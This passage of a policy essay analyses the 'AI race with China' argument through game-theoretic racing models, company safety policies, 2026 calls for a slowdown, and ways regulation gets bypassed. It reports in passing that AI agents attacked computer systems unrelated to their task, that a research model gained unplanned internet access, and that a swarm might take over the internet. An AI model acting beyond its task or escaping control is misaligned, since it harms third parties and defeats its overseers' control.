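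Abiri argues that oversight is part of national security. Without it, AI would soon make cyberattacks and disinformation cheaper, later help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually produce systems that nobody can control. Because capabilities spread within months, a country that rushes to build a dangerous one will soon face adversaries who have it too.

But rapid diffusion also weakens the case for domestic rules. Suppose the United States prevents its own companies from releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and a Chinese company releases an equally capable one three months later. The American rule has provided three months of protection. This may be enough time to repair vulnerable software, but not to prepare for a pandemic. Some rules avoid this problem because they don't depend on who built the model. For instance, companies that screen orders for synthetic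 DNA can refuse a dangerous order no matter which AI helped write it.

Defenders can also argue that a government can regulate later but cannot regain a lost lead. Abiri describes this attitude as "win first, tidy up later." It is sensible for harms that appear gradually and can be put right by a court or later law, such as unfair loan decisions. It is a poor policy for a biological attack or a system that escapes control, because a rule made afterwards would come too late.

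To judge a particular rule, a government must compare how much it changes the chance of each loss:

(fall in the chance of a disaster × cost of the disaster) compared with (rise in the chance of losing × cost of losing)

Suppose an AI disaster and defeat by China would be equally bad. If a duty to report accidents lowered the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point and raised the chance of defeat by a tenth of a point, the government should adopt it. If a licence that takes a year to obtain lowered the chance of a disaster by one point but raised the chance of defeat by five, the government should reject it. On these invented numbers, someone who thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as defeat should accept both rules.

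Real governments don't know these numbers, and people who disagree about AI will estimate them differently. But the comparison shows that a safety rule could be right even if losing is the worse of the two outcomes. The rule might hardly change the chance of losing if, for example, it only requires companies to report the results of tests they already run.

Some supporters of light regulation accept part of this. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, says Congress could address "core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation." Representative Brian Babin, who wants America to win the race, asks for "smart policy, not government control" in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026). Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of a race, want governments to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as they do for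 prescription drugs and coal-fired power plants. They would surely disagree with Babin about many rules, but settling those disagreements would require both sides to say what each rule prevents and how long it takes.

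## Why developers who fear losing take less care

That comparison leaves out developers' own choices about how careful to be, and treats the chance of a disaster as something only a rule can change. A developer who fears losing may choose to be less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how this could happen and what makes it worse.

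### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is the difference between the two:

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

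Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners. The teams' enmity, *e*, measures how much they mind losing to each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Anyone who accepts the last premise of the race argument, that losing would be worse than the harms oversight prevents, has a high *e*.

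Suppose two teams are racing, neither knows how capable it or its rival is, and µ and *e* are both 1. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and no disaster happens, so the race is worth 0.5 to each. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its AI works nine times out of ten, so the race is worth 0.595 × 0.9 to it, or about 0.54. The other team can reason the same way, so both keep lowering their safety.

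The teams stop at 0.5 because a team that went down to 0.4 would again win 59.5 percent of the time, but its AI would work only 40 percent of the time, so the race would be worth 0.24 to it instead of 0.25. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing only its own choice. The race is now worth half as much to each team as it would have been if both had stayed safe, and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent.

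For any number of teams, *n*, that don't know anyone's capability, the level at which they stop is

*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive other formulas for teams that know more. With µ at 1, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
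|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger depends heavily on enmity. Halving enmity between two uninformed teams removes the danger entirely, because beating the rival is no longer worth the risk of a disaster. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, since a team that will probably lose anyway has less to lose by being reckless. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because a larger field is more likely to include a skilled team that can win without taking risks. With µ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of a disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

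More surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will reduce safety to stay ahead. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 when it is 0.8 ahead but only 0.2 when it is 0.2 ahead.

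The last column is probably the closest to reality because AI companies publish test scores when they release a model, although outsiders don't see unreleased models. This supports people such as Aschenbrenner, who want a comfortable American lead to allow time for safety. It also suggests that the leads of a few months that researchers have measured are too small to make anyone careful.

### Adding a regulator

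The model assumes that safety work always slows development. A reader objected in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, that developers will need some kinds of safety to make AI that works in the real world. A coding agent that deletes its users' files, for example, will not sell. The objection is strong for faults that customers notice, but weaker for an AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage.

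Later models change other assumptions. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2020) includes the cost of research and finds that only the strongest teams would take part, so the number of teams is unlikely to be very large. It also finds that a smaller prize along the way, such as profits from less advanced AI, makes it more likely that some team will succeed and makes public control more urgent. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds that the length of the race matters. If a team can achieve supremacy soon, teams that ignore safety win at society's expense, and regulation can help. In a long race, society does better under some conditions if developers take more risks, so a safety rule could do harm.

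The same LessWrong reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In the simplest version, the regulator sets a minimum level of safety. In the example with two uninformed teams, a minimum of 0.8 cuts the chance of a disaster from 50 to 20 percent. Each team still wins half the time, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises from 25 to 40 percent.

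The race argument is about a rule that binds only one side. Suppose one team must keep to a safety level of 0.8 while its rival can choose any level, and the rival knows this. The rival then does best by raising its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.69, because it can now win with less risk. The regulated team wins only 39 percent of the time, but its chance of winning with an AI that works rises from 25 to 31 percent. The chance of a disaster falls to 27 percent.

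If the rival instead stays at 0.5, the regulated team wins with a working AI only 20 percent of the time and would have been better off without the rule. The chance of a disaster still falls to 43 percent. These numbers depend on a very dangerous starting point, in which a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. But they show that losing speed to an unregulated rival need not leave a country worse off.

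### When assurances are enough

The two-team example works like a prisoner's dilemma, since each side gains by cutting corners, but both end up worse off if both do it. Katzke and Futerman's alternative is a trust dilemma, which game theorists usually call a stag hunt. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and each is tempted to chase a hare for fear that the others will.

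Suppose two developers each choose whether to go slow or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice.

| Choice | If the other goes slow | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, a developer that sees a 50 percent chance that the other will go slow should race, because racing is worth 2.5 on average and going slow only 2. If that chance rises to 80 percent, going slow is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. Going slow is the better choice whenever the chance is above two-thirds, so inspections, shared test results or a hotline between governments could solve the problem by making each developer confident enough in the other, without any penalty for racing.

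In the prisoner's dilemma, assurances don't help, because a developer that is certain the other will go slow still gets 5 by racing and only 4 by going slow. But if a law imposes a fine worth 2 points on anyone who races, going slow becomes the better choice whenever there is any chance that the other developer will too. A law also helps in the stag hunt, because each developer knows that the other must obey it.

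Developers may be able to change the incentives that discourage them from cooperating. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that companies cooperate more easily when they trust each other, share the gains from cooperation and the losses from its failure, lose little if another company cheats, and gain little by cheating themselves. The race argument makes cooperation harder because developers who believe it expect whoever cheats to win everything.

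### How belief in a race can create one

In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. The country still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then greatly enlarged its own force.

International relations scholars call this kind of escalation a security dilemma. One country arms itself for defence, its rival takes this as a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. Arbel and Tokson warn that belief in an AI race can start one in the same way. Misjudgement is easier with AI than it was with missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise, so two countries may disagree about who is ahead, and both could enter a war expecting to win.

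Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They argued that race rhetoric could do harm even if nobody was racing yet, because it discourages the patient discussion and cooperation that safety needs and may start a real race. They wanted researchers to present AI as a shared project instead.

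It is hard to test how much talk of a race matters, because a company under real pressure from the race looks much the same from the outside as one using it as "a convenient alibi". Companies would still compete for customers and investors if nobody had ever mentioned China. Arbel and Tokson accept this, but they think that without the idea of a race, developers would take more time over testing, if only to avoid liability.

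### What developers have promised

A few companies' safety policies provide some evidence, because they state what the company will do if a rival is less careful. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In October 2024 it added an exception allowing it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic's contribution to the danger would then be small.

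OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, it wrote that if another frontier developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards can prevent less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere.

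That last promise matters in a race. Armstrong and colleagues describe a cycle in which each team repeatedly lowers its safety a little in response to the others. Two companies that both followed OpenAI's exception could not start this cycle, because neither may lower its safety first. But a third company without such a policy could lead both to lower their safety almost to its own level.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The company also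 cited vague capability thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security measures it could not achieve without government help.

Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to how the leader behaves when all developers know each other's capabilities, since it can be careful without losing only while it is ahead. In exchange for weakening its promise, Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safety measures. Competition may not have been its real reason, but a developer known for caution publicly cited it as a reason to promise less.

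Both companies have since changed their practices. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. By November, OpenAI required safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It is unclear whether the 2025 exception survived the rewrite. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes further voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time." California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety policies they publish, but they can still weaken a policy if they publish the new version and justify the change.

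### The call to slow down in September 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry wanted the AI race to slow down. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to control the pace of AI development, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

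In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Dario Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

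Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, but not to slowing down.

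*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the other leading developers responded within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but the direction was correct.

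Amodei accepted part of the race argument. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian countries, mainly China, because otherwise China would overtake them. He also thought that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. These two claims are hard to reconcile, since Raschka's December estimate of the lead was 93 days and Sacks's was six to nine months. To gain a year or more, America would need China to slow down too.

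President Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation but gave no details. He said America was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." A day later he called the warnings "a hoax." *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) recounts that he also asked on social media when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but the leaders' willingness to risk their own businesses could equally be a reason to believe them.

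Leaders in Congress were more receptive but also offered no concrete steps. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" that would let America keep its edge over China, and proposed a meeting with the industry. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, called for decisive action to slow development.

David Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the companies to slow down on their own if they were so worried. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote. He suspected them of seeking regulatory capture, that is, rules that would protect them from newer rivals. In his view, they already had a reason to be careful, because they would be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Constantin (2026) summarises his position in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*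 as support for product liability over government approval.

Liability discourages recklessness, since a company that causes a disaster has to pay for it. But no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that Amodei described, and a court can act only after the harm is done. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, each also has good reason not to slow down alone.

Developers could escape the pressure to race by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver so that they could discuss safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration opposed. President Trump also resisted a law that would have made an agreement between companies unnecessary.

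There is a real case against the exemption, because competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly can also charge more for old ones, and the companies that asked for it were already ahead. Karpf, a critic of the industry who favours regulation, objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not want the industry to police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

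On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and want triple damages and an injunction. The subscribers have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and allege that the companies made the agreement entirely in public. They say Amodei proposed it, the others accepted, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

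The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The case may fail, because agreeing with an essay is not obviously a contract to do what it recommends. Even so, a lawyer would now advise any chief executive to be careful about discussing a slowdown with a competitor.

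The White House settled on a voluntary agreement. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei called it "a start," and Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility."

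The accord offers assurances without penalties, which could work in a stag hunt if the companies can check on each other. Some checking has begun. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. The United States and China also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents during Xi Jinping's state visit in September. These arrangements make it easier to trust a rival, but none of them limits how fast anyone may develop AI. In November Amodei called for a law setting speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

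### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has shown that a company can pause training without waiting for others. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. On September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

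OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, about an eighth of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed in December. Sacks could fairly cite it to support his view that companies need nobody's permission. But the pause was a brief response to something that had gone wrong, and Amodei was asking for a lasting slowdown before anything worse happened.

OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers, according to a *New York Times* report from the day of the accord that Basu cites. Armstrong and colleagues predict this kind of behaviour, though fear of losing is only one possible explanation for it. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions," but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors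 at the same time.

Anthropic describes the same limit. Amodei wrote in November that a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices, because it attracts the researchers and customers they want, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On their own, the two companies have only admitted evaluators and stopped briefly after an accident, and neither step reduces a lead by much. Even the chief executive who called for a lasting slowdown wants it to bind his competitors as well.

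## How the argument weakens or avoids a regulatory process

Only a government can make a rule that binds every developer, and doing so takes time. Legislatures hold hearings before they vote. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that American agencies usually work by notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone and must consider them before issuing the final version. Opponents can then challenge the rule in court. Someone who thinks a few months could decide the race will see each of these steps as a delay worth avoiding.

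Avoiding a regulatory process is a bypass if someone blocks, scales back, delays or replaces an existing or forthcoming rule, or exempts an activity from it, without the deliberation that such a decision would normally receive. This test concerns only procedure. A bypass can be lawful, and the resulting policy can even be better than the rule it displaced.

A government can repeal a policy openly without skipping any required step. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI publicly and by signature, the same way Biden had issued it. An agency that made a rule after public comment, however, normally has to invite comments again before repealing it.

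A reasoned refusal to regulate doesn't bypass the regulatory process either. In 2024 California's legislature debated and passed SB 1047, a bill on safety tests for the most powerful models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Opponents had used the race argument against the bill. The veto may have been a mistake, but it was part of the normal process.

Regulatory capture is harder to separate from a bypass. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. Diagnosing capture therefore requires knowing who influenced a decision and whether it was a bad one, while a bypass can be identified without knowing either. Capture can occur without a bypass, as when an agency holds every hearing and still writes the rule that the largest company wanted.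 Officials may also bypass a review because they fear China, even if no company asked them to.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a senator introduces a bill that would require safety tests before AI models are released. A committee hears from developers, critics and intelligence officials, several of whom warn about China, and the Senate votes the bill down. Even if the warnings were wrong, the process was not bypassed, because the bill's supporters had a chance to dispute them.

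Suppose the Senate's leaders add two paragraphs to a 900-page budget bill. The paragraphs forbid states to enforce AI laws for five years. No committee has held a hearing on the ban, and a senator can vote against it only by also voting against the bill's hospital funding. This is a bypass even though the Senate votes on the bill. If another senator forces a debate and a separate vote on the ban, the Senate recovers much of the deliberation it had skipped.

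In a third case, an environmental agency lets a data centre run gas turbines without the usual permit and announces the waiver a week later. If such waivers normally require public comment, this is a bypass. If the law allows the agency to act without comment in an emergency, whether this is a bypass depends on whether competition with China is the kind of emergency the legislature meant.

Finally, a developer might rush to release a model on July 28 because a testing rule takes effect on August 1. The developer avoids the rule for that model, but the process is unchanged and its next model will need the tests. It would be a bypass if the developer had instead privately persuaded the regulator to delay the rule by a year.

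### Five routes

A central government can preempt, or block, the rules of lower levels of government. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but Congress did not enact the moratorium. Such a ban removes hearings and votes in up to fifty state legislatures, and if it is part of a larger bill, Congress may not debate it fully either. Preemption is ordinary lawmaking when Congress debates it fully and replaces the state laws with a federal standard.

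Officials can also weaken a rule before they adopt it, by narrowing its definitions, raising its thresholds or shortening its deadlines. The main American case is the 2026 order on reviewing models before release. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act with a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold. Raising a threshold can exempt most developers from a rule, even though the change looks technical. Evidence and public comments lose their value when the draft they addressed has been replaced. If the drafts were never public, outsiders can't tell what was removed.

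Postponing a legal duty keeps it in the statute book but delays when it applies. The EU did this in 2026 with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Courts can't enforce the duty until the new date. A legislature may have good reasons to postpone a rule, for instance if the technical standards aren't ready. But repeated postponement can have the same effect as repeal, without the government having to defend repealing the duty.

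An exemption removes one activity from a rule that still applies to others. The AI Act does not cover purely military systems, and the White House has sought new exclusions from environmental review for data centres. Under such an exclusion, a data centre's neighbours lose the chance to comment, and a court has less to examine because the agency has not written a full assessment. With military systems, secrecy may also keep the evidence from the public.

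The last route replaces binding rules with voluntary ones, such as the one-page accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. No legislature voted on the accord, and a court is unlikely to enforce a "morally binding" promise. A voluntary scheme can also weaken existing laws. The AI Now Institute describes SB 813, a 2025 California bill under which AI companies could certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm.

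### How a race makes deliberation look unaffordable

Politicians usually argue that there is no time for hearings rather than openly argue for skipping them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, which makes the case against a patchwork of state AI laws, says that "unless Congress acts soon, America is at serious risk of ceding its dominance" to China. Nobody knows when the race will end, so the deadline always seems close. This urgency favours measures that lawmakers can complete quickly, such as a ban on rules, which takes less time to write than a system for testing models.

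The race argument also shifts the burden of proof. A regulator normally has to show that a rule would prevent some harm. Under the race argument, it must also show that the rule would not make the country lose its lead, which is nearly impossible because nobody can observe that lead in advance. Opponents need only point to a possible harm. In its 2025 submission to the White House, quoted by Abiri, OpenAI wrote that state laws "could impose burdensome compliance requirements that may hinder" American competitiveness and undermine national security. Few rules would survive if a possible harm were enough to defeat them, though a regulator held to the same standard could justify almost any rule.

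The political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver describe a process they call securitization. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, it will tolerate emergency measures that it would reject in ordinary politics. In the race argument, the threat is Chinese dominance, and the emergency measure may be skipping a hearing or granting an exemption. Abiri thinks this turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival."

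Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, says that officials who favour AI regulation change their position when he brings up China in private. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, a Responsible Statecraft opinion piece critical of the industry, recounts his claim. Andreessen may overrate his own persuasiveness, but his account at least shows why an investor would keep mentioning China.

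Securitization works only if its audience agrees, and Congress did not accept the moratorium even though the measure's supporters warned about China. A security threat can also help a government make rules, as when Biden used a Cold War defence statute to impose reporting duties on AI developers.

Once AI policy becomes a matter of national survival, support for rules can look disloyal. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded campaign group, paid for advertisements that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation." When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials," Transformer reported. Doug Kelly, the American Edge Project's chief executive, claimed that Chinese propaganda was intended to stop Americans from building data centres and that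 lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it." A legislator who expects such attacks has a reason not to request a hearing.

### Threats to relocate

Companies can also warn that they will leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might withdraw from the EU if its regulations were too strict, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. OpenAI stayed, and the AI Act now applies to it. Anthropic told the White House in 2025 that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" and that authoritarian governments were already courting them, but it was warning about the supply of energy, not safety tests.

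A company can put a data centre wherever there is enough electricity, but it can escape a rule on sales only by giving up the customers. The AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, so a developer that moved from Paris to Texas would still have to comply to keep selling in the EU. A threat to leave is therefore most credible against rules on construction and energy, and least credible against rules that apply to everyone who sells in a large market.

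### Campaign groups and super PACs

American business groups cited competition with China to oppose other laws before they used it to oppose AI safety rules. The AI Now Institute reported in 2023 that a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce had argued that a federal privacy bill could make American companies less competitive during a "global race with China" over AI. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI."

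The sums grew with the 2026 midterm elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, as Stan (2026) explains in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

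| Group | Known backers | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Edge Project | Meta | More than $85 million from Meta (Responsible Statecraft) | Less regulation of technology companies |
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025 (Stan) | Light federal rules that override state laws |
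| Build American AI | Not public | At least $10 million planned for advertising (Axios) | Federal rules instead of state ones |
| Public First | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others | About $15 million in one primary (Stan) | Stronger safeguards |

These sums overstate spending on the race argument itself. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, but this includes both networks, and many of the advertisements weren't about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA," Trump's political movement, while another promoted a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Groups that use the slogan about the race also don't always demand fewer rules. The America First Policy Institute (2025), a think tank close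 to Trump, launched a $10 million initiative called "Winning the AI Race" and said it would centre AI policy on American workers.

The spending had little visible success in elections. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier models, in a Democratic congressional primary. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. The group's largest expenditure on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

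Election results may not capture the main effect of super PAC spending. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, writes that much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs. A legislator who saw what Bores faced might quietly drop an AI bill, though the losses in November should weaken that fear.

### What companies asked for in 2025

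The White House invited public comments before it wrote its AI Action Plan, and AI companies used their submissions to say how they wanted AI to be regulated. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, by Transformer's count. The company proposed a "voluntary partnership" between the federal government and companies, and complained that a patchwork of state laws could undermine American leadership. Google asked for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models." Anthropic also appealed to American dominance, but wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

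Companies that submitted these comments were using a public process as intended, not bypassing it. The comments also don't prove that the government got its language from industry. Trump had already made "global AI dominance" national policy in January, two months before the companies replied, and Google quoted the phrase approvingly to the White House. Companies have good reason to use a government's own terms when they ask it for something.

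### What researchers know about industry's influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence through academic research in 10. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems policymakers consider. The race argument can do this by leading policymakers to ask who is ahead instead of what might go wrong.

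In the classic theory of capture, large companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Most of the experts feared the opposite, that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Even so, most did not think American AI policy was captured at the time. They also suggested 14 goals for regulation, from preventing harm to competitiveness, so they would have struggled to agree on what counted as capture, which is harder to establish than whether Congress held a hearing.

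A November 2026 study by Tran and colleagues gives some idea of what an agency loses when it skips public comment. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

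Businesses also reach officials through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, so an agency that cancels a comment period probably loses a larger share of the evidence from universities and civil society groups than of what companies know. But a citation is not necessarily good evidence, and agencies may ignore it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text.

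### The case for avoiding new rules

Defenders of light regulation reply that existing laws already apply to AI. Laws against fraud, discrimination and negligence apply whether or not a company uses AI, and David Sacks makes the same argument about product liability. This is a good answer where an existing law covers the harm, but a weaker one for duties that no existing law imposes, such as reporting a model's test results. It also depends on enforcement. The Action Plan called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and settlements, and the AI Now Institute says the Trump administration has cut staff who enforced existing laws.

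Defenders also argue that rules written early are often wrong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may expose it to regulatory capture, because they must rely on the dominant companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly objects that schools, lawyers, media companies and others whose work AI threatens would try to influence a central AI regulator. Both are serious risks. But waiting is also risky, because, as David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology*, a technology is easiest to regulate before anyone knows what harm it will do and becomes hardest to regulate once the economy depends on it.

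Speed can also be in the public interest. If AI helps find a medicine, a year's delay harms the patients who needed it that year. American law already lets an agency with good cause issue a rule without prior public comment, as long as it gives its reasons and a court can review them. More procedure does not always protect the public. Tran and colleagues suspect that some companies call for "evidence-based policymaking" to delay regulation, and Wei and colleagues list procedural obstruction among industry's methods.

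The warning against hasty lawmaking also applies to deregulation. Congress would be legislating hastily if it used a budget bill to ban state AI laws before it had a standard to replace them.

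## Blocking state AI laws before a federal law exists

Congress came close to blocking state AI laws in 2025 without a federal law to replace them. The fight over these laws had begun a year earlier in California with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

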